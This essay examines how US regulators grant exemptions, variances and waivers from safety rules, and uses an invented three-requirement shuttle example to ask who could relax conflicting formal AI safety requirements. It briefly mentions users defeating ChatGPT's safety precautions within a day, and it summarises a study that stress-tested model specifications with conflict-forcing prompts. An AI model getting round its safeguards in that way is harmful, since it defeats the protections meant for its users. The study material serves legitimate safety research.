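# Regulatory exemptions, variances and special permits as precedents for relaxing AI safety requirements

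## What an exemption is, and when AI safety requirements cannot all be met

Safety regulators write rules for whole classes of things, such as passenger aircraft, coal mines or heavy trucks, but a rule that suits the class can fit one member badly. Many regulators can then grant an exemption, which excuses a named party from the rule, usually on condition that it takes some other precaution. American agencies handle thousands of requests for exemptions every year.

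A similar need could arise with artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a list of safety requirements before anyone relies on it. These requirements may contradict one another, particularly if several parties contributed to the list, and then no system can meet them all and no sound proof can exist. This raises the question of who may excuse a system from one of the requirements, and how. The law of exemptions is a natural place to look for an answer, although regulators built it mostly for rules that fit a case badly, and less often for rules that nobody could obey.

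### Exemptions and their neighbours

An exemption is a regulator's advance decision that a named party does not have to follow a specific rule, which still applies to everyone else. The party that requests the exemption is called the petitioner. Because the exemption is granted before the petitioner acts, a petitioner who follows its terms does not break the rule.

Waiver, variance and special permit are names that particular statutes and agencies give to kinds of exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished waivers from exemptions in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It used "waiver" where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse a party from a requirement, and "exemption" where the agency has only implied authority to do so. ACUS adopted these meanings only for that recommendation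 and acknowledged that agencies use both words in other ways.

Agencies use different terms for permission to depart from a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes petitions for "exemption" from its aviation rules and petitions for "waiver" of its commercial space rules. At the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, a waiver is limited by statute to three months. The Mine Safety and Health Administration calls its version a petition for modification. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson 2018) surveyed nine agencies and found that the lack of shared definitions made the agencies hard to compare.

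Exempting a party from a rule differs from amending the rule. Under the FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), a party files a petition for exemption to seek relief from a current regulation, and a petition for rulemaking to ask the agency to adopt, amend or repeal one. An airline would petition for exemption if a rule did not fit one unusual aircraft, and for rulemaking if it thought the rule was out of date for everybody. The distinction can be unclear in practice, and ACUS advises an agency that has approved many similar exemptions to consider revising the rule.

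A petitioner to the FAA must also explain why the exemption would not harm safety, or how it would provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the substitute measure protects at least as well as the rule it replaces. The agency normally publishes a summary of the petition and asks for comments. This is a form of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed decision and considers the public's written responses before deciding.

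Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to act against a breach. It can look like an exemption, but the rule remains binding. The motor carrier agency told Nielson that it carried out almost 8,000 investigations in the 2016 fiscal year and found violations in nearly all of them. It issued about 4,400 notices of claim, which formally allege a breach. It issued none in the other 3,000 or more cases, but those carriers did not gain permission to continue their violations. The FAA said that whatever action it takes, the violator "must return to compliance, now and for the future".

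That condition makes enforcement discretion a poor remedy for requirements that contradict one another. A trucking company can repair its brakes, but no change to an AI system would bring it into compliance with contradictory requirements. The system would stay in breach for as long as it ran, and its developer would depend on the regulator continuing not to enforce. With an exemption, the developer and everyone else would at least know which requirement no longer applied.

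The FAA also issues special conditions, which people could mistake for exemptions. A special condition is a regulation that applies to one particular aircraft design. The FAA issues one when the existing airworthiness rules lack adequate safety standards for a novel or unusual feature of the design. A special condition therefore adds a requirement, whereas an exemption removes one. An AI system could well need both, since old rules may not cover some of its features and may forbid others for reasons that no longer hold. But a special condition cannot help when the existing requirements contradict each other, because adding a requirement does not make it possible to meet the others together.

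### Guaranteed safe AI

Contradictions matter more when requirements take a mathematical form, because a mathematical check excludes the tacit allowances that a human inspector makes. The best-known proposal for putting AI safety requirements in that form is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from the limits of testing. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any does not show that none exists. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways round its safety precautions within a day.

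The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *formal safety specification* states the safety requirements mathematically, so that a computer can check whether a system meets them. A *verifier* is a program or procedure that takes the system, the world model and the specification, and tries to produce either a proof that the system always meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails.

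For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's components, other road users and their behavior, the weather and the shape of the road. The specification might include rules against collisions and unlawful driving. The verifier would have to show that the car's software follows those rules in every situation the world model allows, or in all but a stated fraction of them.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, a property proved over 100 steps will hold with a probability of at least about 90%. They also rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. They count only the top three levels as giving a strong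 guarantee, and the lowest of these requires a way to calculate how much of the space of possible situations the check has covered so far.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. Hope that governments will soon require this has faded. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme's director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this was less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

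*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents built on language models. It found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the system less useful. Only run-time monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works and looks at most a few steps ahead, had reached production use.

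AI systems are taking over much of the work of finding proofs. Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people need to audit those most carefully. A verifier can establish that a system meets its specification, but whoever wrote the specification has to judge whether its requirements are the right ones and whether they can all be met together.

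### Why requirements conflict

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and that "collective deliberation" should ideally determine them, but their definition does not say who should deliberate. Several parties would probably contribute. For a vehicle, the manufacturer's engineers worry about component failures, a passengers' group about injuries on board, and a road authority about the traffic behind. Each can write a requirement that makes sense given its own concern without knowing what the others have written, so the requirements may be incompatible.

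Ammann treats this as an open research problem. Specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and the ARIA programme is looking for ways to let the affected groups deliberate over these choices. It is also interested in bargaining solutions, which are formulas for calculating a compromise from each party's stated preferences. Such a formula could resolve many conflicts before a specification is final, but the parties would first have to accept the formula and agree on who counts as a party.

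There is good evidence that requirements written for AI systems in ordinary language already conflict, even when they have a single author. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's published model spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

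Zhang and colleagues put the requests to twelve leading models, and in more than 70,000 cases the models' behaviour diverged substantially. They then asked three AI models to judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the spec. In a random sample of the requests, all five answers fell short in 1.1% of cases. Where the OpenAI models disagreed sharply, all five fell short in 5.1% of cases. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles in the spec that directly contradicted each other.

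The requests were meant to provoke conflict, so the percentages do not show how often it arises in everyday use. The three judges also agreed with one another only moderately. Five failures out of five do not prove that no acceptable answer existed, because when principles are written in ordinary language, someone can usually argue that a cleverer answer would have satisfied both. A computer can often determine whether such an answer exists if the principles are formally specified.

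According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, automatic translation from ordinary language into formal language tends to produce formulas that are well formed but do not mean what the author intended. A contradiction between two formulas may therefore be a translation error, so the first step is to ask each author whether the formula states the requirement correctly.

### A shuttle with three requirements

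Some contradictions survive that check. Requirements are *jointly infeasible* when no design or action can satisfy them together, though a system could satisfy each of them without the others. The following example is invented. An AI system drives a shuttle bus, which carries standing passengers along a fast road. Its formal safety specification contains three requirements:

- **R1.** The shuttle must stop within 4 seconds of a fault.
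- **R2.** It must never brake harder than 2 m/s² with standing passengers on board.
- **R3.** It must travel at no less than 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) on the fast road until a fault occurs.

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Stopping from 12 m/s in 4 seconds therefore requires braking at 12/4 = 3 m/s², but R2 allows only 2 m/s². A shuttle braking at 2 m/s² loses 8 m/s in 4 seconds, so it can meet R1 and R2 only if it starts at 8 m/s or less, and R3 requires 12 m/s. Uneven braking does not help, because the average over the 4 seconds must still be at least 3 m/s². At some moment the shuttle would have to brake at least that hard. Any delay before the brakes take hold leaves less time to stop, so the shuttle would have to brake even harder.

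Yet any two of the requirements can be met together. The table shows what the shuttle can do when the third is relaxed. The last column is the distance it travels after the fault, v²/2a.

| Requirement that gives way | Speed before the fault | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (stop within 4 seconds) | 12 m/s | 2 m/s² | 6 s | 36 m |
| R2 (brake no harder than 2 m/s²) | 12 m/s | 3 m/s² | 4 s | 24 m |
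| R3 (travel at 12 m/s or more) | 8 m/s | 2 m/s² | 4 s | 16 m |

A group of requirements like this one, which cannot all be met together but can be if any one is removed, is a *minimal conflict set*. Software can often find such a set in a specification with thousands of requirements. A *relaxation* weakens or removes requirements so that the rest can be met. Each row of the table gives one, but there are also intermediate relaxations. For example, the shuttle could travel at 12 m/s, brake at 2.4 m/s² and stop in 5 seconds, which weakens both R1 and R2 a little. Any combination works if the speed is at most the braking rate multiplied by the time allowed.

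The mathematics shows the three ways out but not which one to choose. The slow shuttle has the shortest stopping distance, but the table leaves out the risk of cars running into the back of a vehicle doing 29 km/h on a fast road. It also leaves out the standing passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s². A richer world model could estimate both kinds of injury, but somebody would still have to make a value judgment about how many falls on board are as bad as one collision from behind.

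Dalrymple and colleagues leave room for such a decision. Their self-driving car has a "rulebook", a set of rules with a ranking, so that a lower rule can yield to a higher one. If the shuttle's rulebook ranked R1 and R3 above R2, the shuttle would keep its speed and brake at 3 m/s². But the verifier takes the ranking as given, and a ranking of this type may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Someone has to supply the ranking, or complete it when unranked rules conflict. The *arbiter* is the body with authority to decide which of several conflicting requirements gives way. For the shuttle, it could be the manufacturer, a court or a safety regulator.

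## The grounds on which a regulator may excuse a safety rule

A regulator could act as arbiter for the shuttle only if the law let it excuse the operator from R1, R2 or R3 for a reason, which lawyers call a ground, that fits the case. ACUS notes that agencies can issue exemptions only if the law authorises them to, and must not issue them arbitrarily. Statutes and regulations therefore tend to list the acceptable grounds, and a petitioner has to show that its case falls under one of them.

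A regulator may excuse a safety rule because it contradicts another rule or requires something that nobody can do. A regulator may also excuse a rule if obeying it would put people in more danger, achieve nothing in the case at hand, or cost far more than expected when the rule was written. Contradiction is the obvious ground when requirements cannot all be met together, but it is narrow, so a petitioner in that position may have to argue one of the others.

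### When two rules conflict

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has put this ground in writing. Its exemption rule is section 50.12 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.12 for short. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 50.12 Specific exemptions* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online code), has two parts. The exemption must be lawful, must present no "undue risk to the public health and safety", and must be consistent with the common defence and security. The commission will also not consider it unless "special circumstances" are present, and there are six of these:

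1. In the case at hand, the regulation clashes with something else that the commission requires.
2. Applying it would not serve the rule's underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve that purpose.
3. Compliance would cause undue hardship, or costs significantly above those that the commission contemplated or that others in a similar position bear.
4. The exemption would bring a benefit to public health and safety that compensates for any loss of safety.
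5. The relief would be temporary, and the applicant has made good-faith efforts to comply.
6. Some other material circumstance exists that the commission did not consider when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

Proving a conflict meets only the second part of the test, and the plant must still be safe enough without the rule. Section 50.12 also does not specify which of two conflicting regulations should be relaxed. The petitioner asks for relief from one of them, and the commission judges whether granting it would create an undue risk. If the shuttle's operator petitioned under such a rule for relief from R2, the regulator could grant it without considering whether R1 or R3 would be better to relax, though a careful regulator would make that comparison anyway.

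The first circumstance also covers only conflicts among the commission's own requirements. A conflict between a reactor rule and a state's environmental law would have to qualify under another circumstance, probably the sixth. Conflict among the commission's own rules is a standard ground for exemption, though. NRC's *§ 95.11 Specific exemptions* includes it in a different part of the regulations, and so does the new Part 53, a licensing framework meant to suit any reactor technology. *§ 53.080*, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, also lists conflict first.

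The ongoing rewrite of American nuclear regulation has so far left the list unchanged. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its rules. The commission's main licensing proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out in July 2026 and amends nothing between § 50.10 and § 50.33. In October the commission completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order, which lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The larger proposal is not yet final. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, was targeting the end of 2026 or early 2027 for the commissioners' review.

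The proposal would, however, reduce the need for section 50.12 by letting applicants justify alternatives to many fixed criteria inside the licence application itself. Nieh called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", and another NRC official, Mike Franovich, told reporters that the goal is to stop regulating by exemption, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). People who write a formal safety specification could similarly write the alternative into the requirement, for instance by giving R2 a higher braking limit for emergency stops. They would still need some form of exemption for conflicts they did not foresee.

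### When compliance is impossible

Anyone who buries hazardous waste in the United States must first treat it to a level, or by a method, set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency based these standards on the performance of the best demonstrated technology, but EPA's *Hazardous waste* acknowledges that some wastes are much harder to treat than the ones it evaluated. The eCFR's *§ 268.44 Variance from a treatment standard* therefore allows a variance where it is "not physically possible" to meet the standard. Merely failing to reach the level is not enough, because the petitioner must show that the cause is the waste itself, with physical or chemical properties that differ significantly from those of the waste EPA analysed.

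The variance then sets a different limit for one waste from one factory. The ordinary limit for selenium in the standard leaching test is 5.7 milligrams per litre. Dust from a glass factory in Vernon, California, may release up to 51 if a named company treats it at a named site, or up to 59 if a different company treats it in Nevada and keeps within a set ratio of waste to reagent.

EPA can also grant a variance where treatment is possible but "inappropriate". When it clarified the rule, EPA explained that it regards this as an independent test. The Department of Energy obtained such a variance in 2024 for 2,000 gallons of radioactive tank waste at Hanford, a former plutonium works in Washington State. EPA had required this kind of waste to be turned into glass. The variance lets the department solidify the waste by a simpler method, but nobody may bury it until its hazardous constituents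 are below the usual numerical limits.

For every treatment variance, the petitioner must show that complying with the variance is enough to minimise threats to human health and the environment. The Safe Drinking Water Act similarly requires the state regulator to find that a variance or exemption will not result in an "unreasonable risk to health" before granting it. A water system can get a variance if it cannot meet a contaminant limit because of the quality of the raw water reasonably available to it, provided that it installs the best available treatment. It can get an exemption if it cannot comply because of "compelling factors", which may include economic ones, and it then gets a timetable for complying.

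The impossibility provisions test one standard against one set of physical facts, so they do not cover joint infeasibility. Each of the shuttle's requirements is possible on its own, though nobody can comply with all three. The operator could argue that R1 is impossible for a vehicle that must obey R2 and R3, but this works only if the regulator treats R2 and R3 as fixed, as water law treats the river. A regulator who does that has already decided that R1 is the requirement to relax. An operator who preferred to be rid of R2 could argue just as soundly that R2 is impossible with R1 and R3 held fixed.

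### When obeying the rule is more dangerous

Coal-mining law allows a safety standard to be modified if it would make miners less safe. Section 101(c) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (30 U.S.C. 811(c)) lets a mine operator, or the miners' representative, petition to modify a standard at a particular mine. *Petition for Modification of Application of an Existing Mandatory Safety Standard* (2021), a notice from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, gives two possible grounds. Either an alternative method will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection", or the standard will "result in a diminution of safety to the miners". The petition must state which ground it relies on.

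The Federal Mine Safety & Health Review Commission's *MSHA v. Penn Allegh Coal* (1981) concerned a safety rule that would have endangered the workers it was meant to protect. A federal standard required canopies on electric machinery at the coal face to shield operators from falling rock. Penn Allegh worked a seam where the machines had as little as 47 inches of height. The company argued that a canopy high enough for a driver to work under safely would be too high to pass safely beneath the roof. A judge agreed, finding that the company's coal drill needed 48.5 inches to run safely with the canopy the government had proposed.

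Penn Allegh still lost, because it had not petitioned for relief for the drill. In January 1976, while its petition for many of its other machines was pending, the government cited the company for running the drill without a canopy. A judge granted part of that petition the next year, and both sides appealed. When the government sought a penalty over the drill, the company argued in its defence that a canopy would have been dangerous. The review commission declined to decide whether that was true, and held that the company had to raise the danger in a petition before using it as a defence.

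Outside the mines, employers accused of breaking a standard under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 have a similar "greater hazard" defence. The employer must show that complying is more hazardous than not complying, that it has no other way to protect its workers, and that applying for a variance would be inappropriate. The last requirement usually means that the employer must apply to the regulator for a variance. General Electric objected that this punishes an employer who was right about the danger. A federal appeals court answered in 1978 that some employers will be wrong, and that letting them skip the application would allow them to gamble "with the lives and limbs" of their employees.

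The review commission admitted in a footnote that, if Penn Allegh was right, literal compliance would have exposed miners to a hazard. It answered that mine operators can ask for interim relief while a petition is pending. That seems a fair answer only if the regulator acts quickly, and Penn Allegh's 1975 petition was still under appeal in 1981.

The case is a warning to AI developers, who may be tempted, when they find a contradiction, to pick the least bad breach and defend it later. It also shows how hard it can be to agree that a conflict is real. The government offered a redesigned canopy that might have fitted, but the judge refused to consider it because nobody had built or tested one. Similarly, the shuttle's three requirements conflict only while passengers stand, so giving everyone a seat would end the conflict. Before granting an exemption, a regulator would have to decide whether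 that counts as a way to comply or as a different bus service.

The diminution-of-safety ground can apply to contradictory requirements when obeying one defeats the protection the other provides, as obeying R1 does for the shuttle's standing passengers. The petitioner would still have to show that obeying the rule leaves people less safe overall, so the shuttle's operator would have to weigh falls against collisions. If the two harms are about equal, the operator cannot use this ground, even though the requirements still contradict each other.

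### When the purpose is met another way, or not served

Many petitioners argue that they can achieve a rule's purpose by other means, not that the rule is harmful or impossible to follow. The first ground in the Mine Act covers this argument, as does the permanent variance in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires the employer to make the workplace "as safe and healthful as" the standard would have made it. For example, a variance in EPA's table excuses the company EnergySolutions from burning certain toxic wastes that also carry radioactive contamination. It may instead heat the waste in a vacuum to drive off the contaminants, so long as it follows a testing plan written for those wastes.

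When a safety rule is no longer needed in a particular case, the regulator might excuse it without requiring a substitute. The NRC's second special circumstance covers rules whose application is "not necessary to achieve the underlying purpose". In 2015 the commission used it to exempt the closed San Onofre plant in California from most off-site emergency planning requirements. The reactors had shut down permanently and the spent fuel had cooled for years, so the plant could no longer cause the kind of accident those requirements were meant to address.

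EPA has a more exact version for contaminated soil. It can grant a variance where the treatment standard would require reducing contamination below the level needed to minimise threats, or below the natural background level at the disposal site. In the first case, the substitute standard must keep a person's added lifetime cancer risk generally between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The petitioner may not count fences, caps or other controls added after disposal. Few grounds for exemption include a numerical limit on the remaining risk, and this one would be easy to write as a formal specification.

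A regulator can judge whether an exemption would serve a rule's purpose only if it knows what that purpose was. Regulators usually publish their reasons when they adopt a rule, so a petitioner can look them up. R2, however, consists of a number and a condition, with no stated purpose. If the limit of 2 m/s² was meant to prevent falls, better handholds might serve that purpose at 2.4 m/s². If it was chosen because elderly passengers find harder braking frightening, handholds may not help. A verifier doesn't need to know the purpose, but an arbiter could hardly decide without it, which is a good reason to record the purpose of each requirement beside the formula.

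### Hardship

Almost every safety rule costs somebody money, so a general exemption for hardship would leave few rules in force. The party that saves money from an exemption also rarely bears the risk. Neither ground in the Mine Act mentions cost. The temporary variance in the Occupational Safety and Health Act is for employers who cannot comply by a standard's effective date because they cannot get staff or materials, or finish building work, in time. It lasts at most a year and can be renewed twice, and the employer must have a programme for complying.

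The NRC accepts hardship as a special circumstance only when it is "undue" or when the costs are significantly higher than the commission expected or than others pay. The exemption must still pass the safety test. A separate provision on engineering codes permits an alternative when compliance would cause hardship without a compensating increase in quality or safety.

Drinking-water law goes furthest, letting small systems that cannot afford to comply seek a special variance, though never from the rules on microbes, which can make people ill within days. The legislature decided in advance that no amount of hardship can justify relaxing those rules. Whoever writes an AI specification could protect some requirements in the same way, and the arbiter would then have to look for a relaxation among the others. The writers would have to check that the protected requirements can all be met together,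 because otherwise the arbiter would face a deadlock among requirements it could not relax.

Hardship is a weak ground for excusing requirements that contradict each other, because extra money cannot make them consistent. It matters when the operator could avoid the contradiction but doing so would be expensive. The shuttle's operator might say that it cannot afford seats for everyone or that no one will ride a slower bus. A regulator used to these statutes would probably ask how much safety the extra spending would add.

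### Superfund: many laws and one clean-up

The clean-up of contaminated land is the nearest legal counterpart to a specification with many authors. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), known as Superfund, covers the worst sites in the United States, and EPA chooses the remedy at most of them. One site may have solvents in the groundwater, metals in a stream and a leaking landfill, all under different laws. According to EPA's *Applicable or Relevant and Appropriate Requirements (ARARs)*, the finished remedy must "attain or waive" the federal environmental requirements that apply to it or are relevant and appropriate, and any stricter state requirements. The legislators and agencies that wrote these requirements did not have the site in mind, or often one another's rules.

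EPA has unusual authority over the remedy because other agencies cannot block it by withholding a permit. Under the clean-up regulations on CustomsMobile, work on the site needs no federal, state or local permit, though the remedy must still meet the substance of the other agencies' requirements. EPA also works from a fixed list of requirements. Under a rule that EPA quotes in a memorandum, the remedy must attain the requirements identified when the agency signs its record of decision, the document that announces the chosen remedy, or the agency must provide grounds for a waiver.

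Section 121(d)(4) of the Act (42 U.S.C. 9621(d)(4)) contains six grounds for a waiver, which the Federal Facilities Academy's *Determining ARARs at Federal Facility Sites* (2024), a training manual, treats as the alternative to compliance:

- **Interim measure.** The action is part of a larger clean-up that will meet the requirement when it is complete.
- **Greater risk.** Compliance would create more risk to health and the environment than the alternatives.
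- **Technical impracticability.** Compliance is technically impracticable "from an engineering perspective".
- **Equivalent performance.** Another method will reach an equivalent standard.
- **Inconsistent state practice.** The requirement is a state's, and the state has not applied it consistently in similar circumstances.
- **Fund balancing.** The government's clean-up fund alone is paying, and compliance would take too much from other threatened sites.

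The six grounds do not include a conflict between requirements. If two laws contradict each other at a site, EPA has to argue that obeying both is impracticable or that obeying one creates the greater risk. EPA also cannot waive the Act's separate requirement that every remedy protect human health and the environment, because none of the six grounds applies to it.

The order in which EPA decides is more useful as a precedent than the wording of the grounds. The agency compares whole remedies. Each must protect health and either meet the other requirements or qualify for a waiver. EPA then weighs how long the remedy will last, how much contamination it treats, what dangers the work itself creates, whether anyone can carry it out and what it costs. It also considers the views of the state and the local community. After choosing a remedy, it waives the requirements that the remedy cannot meet.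 The NRC starts from the one rule that a petitioner wants to escape, whereas a regulator following EPA's method would compare all three versions of the shuttle to decide which makes the best bus.

A state whose requirement is waived has an unusual remedy. If EPA waives the requirement in a court settlement with the polluters, the state can intervene and argue that the evidence does not support the waiver. If the state loses, it can still have the requirement met by paying the extra cost. This option works only when money is enough to meet the requirement. A road authority that lost R3 could not restore it by paying while R1 and R2 remained in force.

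EPA's *Summary of Technical Impracticability Waivers at National Priorities List Sites*, published in 2012, found that the agency had issued 91 waivers on the ground of impracticability at 85 sites between 1988 and 2011. EPA had listed more than 1,600 sites by then, so about one in twenty had such a waiver. It issued at most eleven in a year, and none in 2008 or 2010. Of the 91 waivers, 85 concerned groundwater, at least in part. Complex geology was a reason for 54 of those 85, and liquids that do not mix with water, such as many solvents, were a reason for 47. Contradiction between laws was not among the common reasons.

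"Impracticable" was a matter of degree, which left room for judgement. Of the 56 waivers with information on time, more than 90% involved periods of over a century, so in many cases the standard could eventually be met. A minimal conflict set leaves no such room for judgement, provided the parties accept the world model. The use of waivers also varied by office. The mid-Atlantic region issued 19 and the south-eastern region none, and geology may not explain the whole difference. EPA did not evaluate whether the decisions were right. Halmstad, Sinton and Ott (2025), in *Technical Impracticability Waivers*, argue that impracticability is underused as a ground for waivers at contaminated sediment sites, where material arriving from upstream can limit how clean a site will stay. They are consultants in the field, and their clients may well include parties who would benefit from more waivers.

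The first waiver in EPA's list, from 1988, concerned the Charles-George landfill in Massachusetts. Contamination had spread to groundwater in the bedrock more than 100 feet down. The water contained arsenic, cadmium and benzene, with benzene reaching 69 parts per billion against a drinking-water limit of 5. EPA waived the drinking-water limits for these three substances in the deep bedrock east of the landfill. It still required pumping and treating the shallower water and capping the landfill.

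EPA gave several reasons for not treating the deep groundwater. It did not know how far the contamination extended and could not reliably predict the flow through rock, so it thought extracting all the contamination was infeasible. Heavy pumping might also draw contamination down from the shallow layers, which is equally an argument under the greater-risk ground. Nearby residents would get a municipal water supply. Once the cap and the shallow treatment had cut off the source, EPA expected natural processes to bring the water within the limits about 1,000 feet east of the landfill. It promised to monitor the groundwater and to consider further action if conditions grew worse.

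Some of this reasoning was weaker than it looked. EPA did not estimate how long natural recovery would take, and the documents it later reviewed did not define the boundary of the zone the waiver covered. The case for relaxing the requirement also depended on substitute precautions, at least one of which was not fully in place. The waiver assumed that nobody would drink the deep water, but in 2010, more than twenty years later, a review was still recommending legal controls to prevent people from using contaminated groundwater, along with more monitoring.

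### The grounds compared

In the table, "fit" means how well the ground covers jointly infeasible requirements.

| Ground | Provision | What the petitioner or agency must show | Fit with joint infeasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules conflict | 10 CFR 50.12(a)(2)(i) | A conflict with another NRC requirement, and no undue risk | Direct, but only for one agency's rules |
| Compliance is impossible | 40 CFR 268.44(a)(1) and (h)(1) | The waste differs from what EPA analysed and nobody can treat it to the standard; the variance minimises threats | Only if the other requirements count as fixed |
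| Source water is too poor | Safe Drinking Water Act, 42 U.S.C. 300g-4 | The system cannot meet the limit with the best treatment; no unreasonable risk to health | Only if the other requirements count as fixed |
| Compliance reduces safety | Mine Act, 30 U.S.C. 811(c) | The standard diminishes the safety of miners at that mine | Good if one way out is clearly safer |
| Greater hazard | Defence under the Occupational Safety and Health Act | Compliance is more hazardous, no other protection exists, and a variance application would be inappropriate | Poor, since it normally sends the employer to seek a variance |
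| Purpose met another way | 30 U.S.C. 811(c); 29 U.S.C. 655(d) | The substitute protects at least as well | Good if a substitute exists for one requirement |
| Purpose not served | 10 CFR 50.12(a)(2)(ii) | The rule does not serve its purpose, or is not needed for it, in this case; no undue risk | Good if one requirement is redundant |
| Hardship | 10 CFR 50.12(a)(2)(iii); 42 U.S.C. 300g-5 | Undue or unusual cost (NRC), or compelling factors (drinking water), within a limit on risk | Poor, since money cannot remove a contradiction |
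| Superfund: greater risk | 42 U.S.C. 9621(d)(4)(B) | Compliance creates more risk than the alternatives | Good, and it covers many laws at once |
| Superfund: impracticability | 42 U.S.C. 9621(d)(4)(C) | Compliance is technically impracticable | Plausible, though EPA has mostly used it for geology and chemistry |
| Superfund: equivalent performance | 42 U.S.C. 9621(d)(4)(D) | Another method reaches an equivalent standard | Good if a substitute exists for one requirement |
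| Superfund: interim measure, state practice, fund balancing | 42 U.S.C. 9621(d)(4)(A), (E), (F) | Later compliance, inconsistent state enforcement, or greater need at other sites | Poor, except that inconsistent enforcement may be a reason to relax one requirement first |

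## How a petition is filed, published and decided

A petitioner with good grounds still has to make its case to the regulator, usually in public. The FAA's procedure (14 CFR part 11) lets outsiders object before the agency decides. Boeing filed a petition this way in 2023 and withdrew it two months later, after it met opposition. In 2025 the White House used a much quicker procedure for exemptions from air-pollution rules, in which factories applied by email and the public could not comment on the requests.

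### A petition to the FAA

The petitioner files through Regulations.gov, the government's public website for rulemaking documents. The petitioner must name the exact sections of the regulations from which it seeks relief and explain how much relief it wants and why. It must also argue that the exemption is in the public interest, which the FAA rule defines as benefiting "the public as a whole", and show that the exemption would either not harm safety or provide a level of safety equivalent to the rule's.

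The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* shortens this test to public interest and "an equivalent level of safety". The full test is slightly more lenient. If an aircraft never encounters the danger a rule addresses, the petitioner can argue that an exemption would not reduce safety, without offering a substitute safeguard.

The FAA can exempt a party from its own regulations, but not from a statute or from a regulation that implements a statutory requirement. An arbiter for AI could face a similar limit. Suppose a legislature had fixed the shuttle's stopping time (R1) and minimum speed (R3) by statute, and a regulator had added the braking limit (R2). The regulator could then relax only R2, even if the shuttle would be safer below the minimum speed.

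A petitioner must file at least 120 days before it needs the exemption. The FAA may close an incomplete petition without further notice, according to its filing instructions, *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking*. Part 11 sets no deadline for the FAA's decision. Four months is short in aircraft development, but an AI developer may release several versions of a system in that time. An exemption for one version might be out of date before it took effect, unless the regulator defined in advance which changes would need a new petition.

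The FAA normally invites comments on a petition for exemption through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the docket number, the petitioner's name, the rules at issue and the petitioner's own summary of its request and reasons. The public usually has 20 days to comment. The FAA does not generally invite comments on petitions for rulemaking, because it will publish any resulting proposed rule for comment. An exemption has no such later stage, so this period may be the public's only chance to object before the decision.

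The notice has to identify the rule that the petitioner wants to escape, but it does not have to identify any other rule that conflicts with it. If the shuttle's operator petitioned for relief from R2, the passengers' group would see that its braking limit might be relaxed. The road authority might ignore the notice, not realising that the regulator could resolve the conflict by relaxing R3 instead. An AI regulator could prevent this by requiring the petitioner to list the whole minimal conflict set and by notifying the author of each requirement in it.

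The FAA may skip publication if there is good cause not to delay. It considers whether a grant would set a precedent, whether it has granted identical relief before, whether delay would harm the petitioner and whether the petitioner filed on time. The last factor discourages petitioners from creating an emergency by filing late. Skipping publication makes sense for repeat requests if the public could comment on the first one.

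The FAA office responsible for the rule reviews the petition, usually along with a lawyer from the regulations division. The agency then writes to the petitioner and puts a copy of its decision in the public docket. When the FAA rewrote Part 11, its draft accidentally left out the promise to notify petitioners, but the agency restored it in the final rule after several commenters noticed (FAA, 2000).

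A petitioner whose request is denied has 60 days to ask the FAA to reconsider. The petitioner must either present a significant new fact and explain why it was left out before, or show that the agency made an important factual error or misread a law, regulation or precedent. Part 11 gives no equivalent right to someone who objects to a granted exemption. That person would have to go to court, which rarely happens. FAA officials interviewed for Nielson's survey of agencies could remember only one lawsuit over such a decision, and it ended without a formal ruling.

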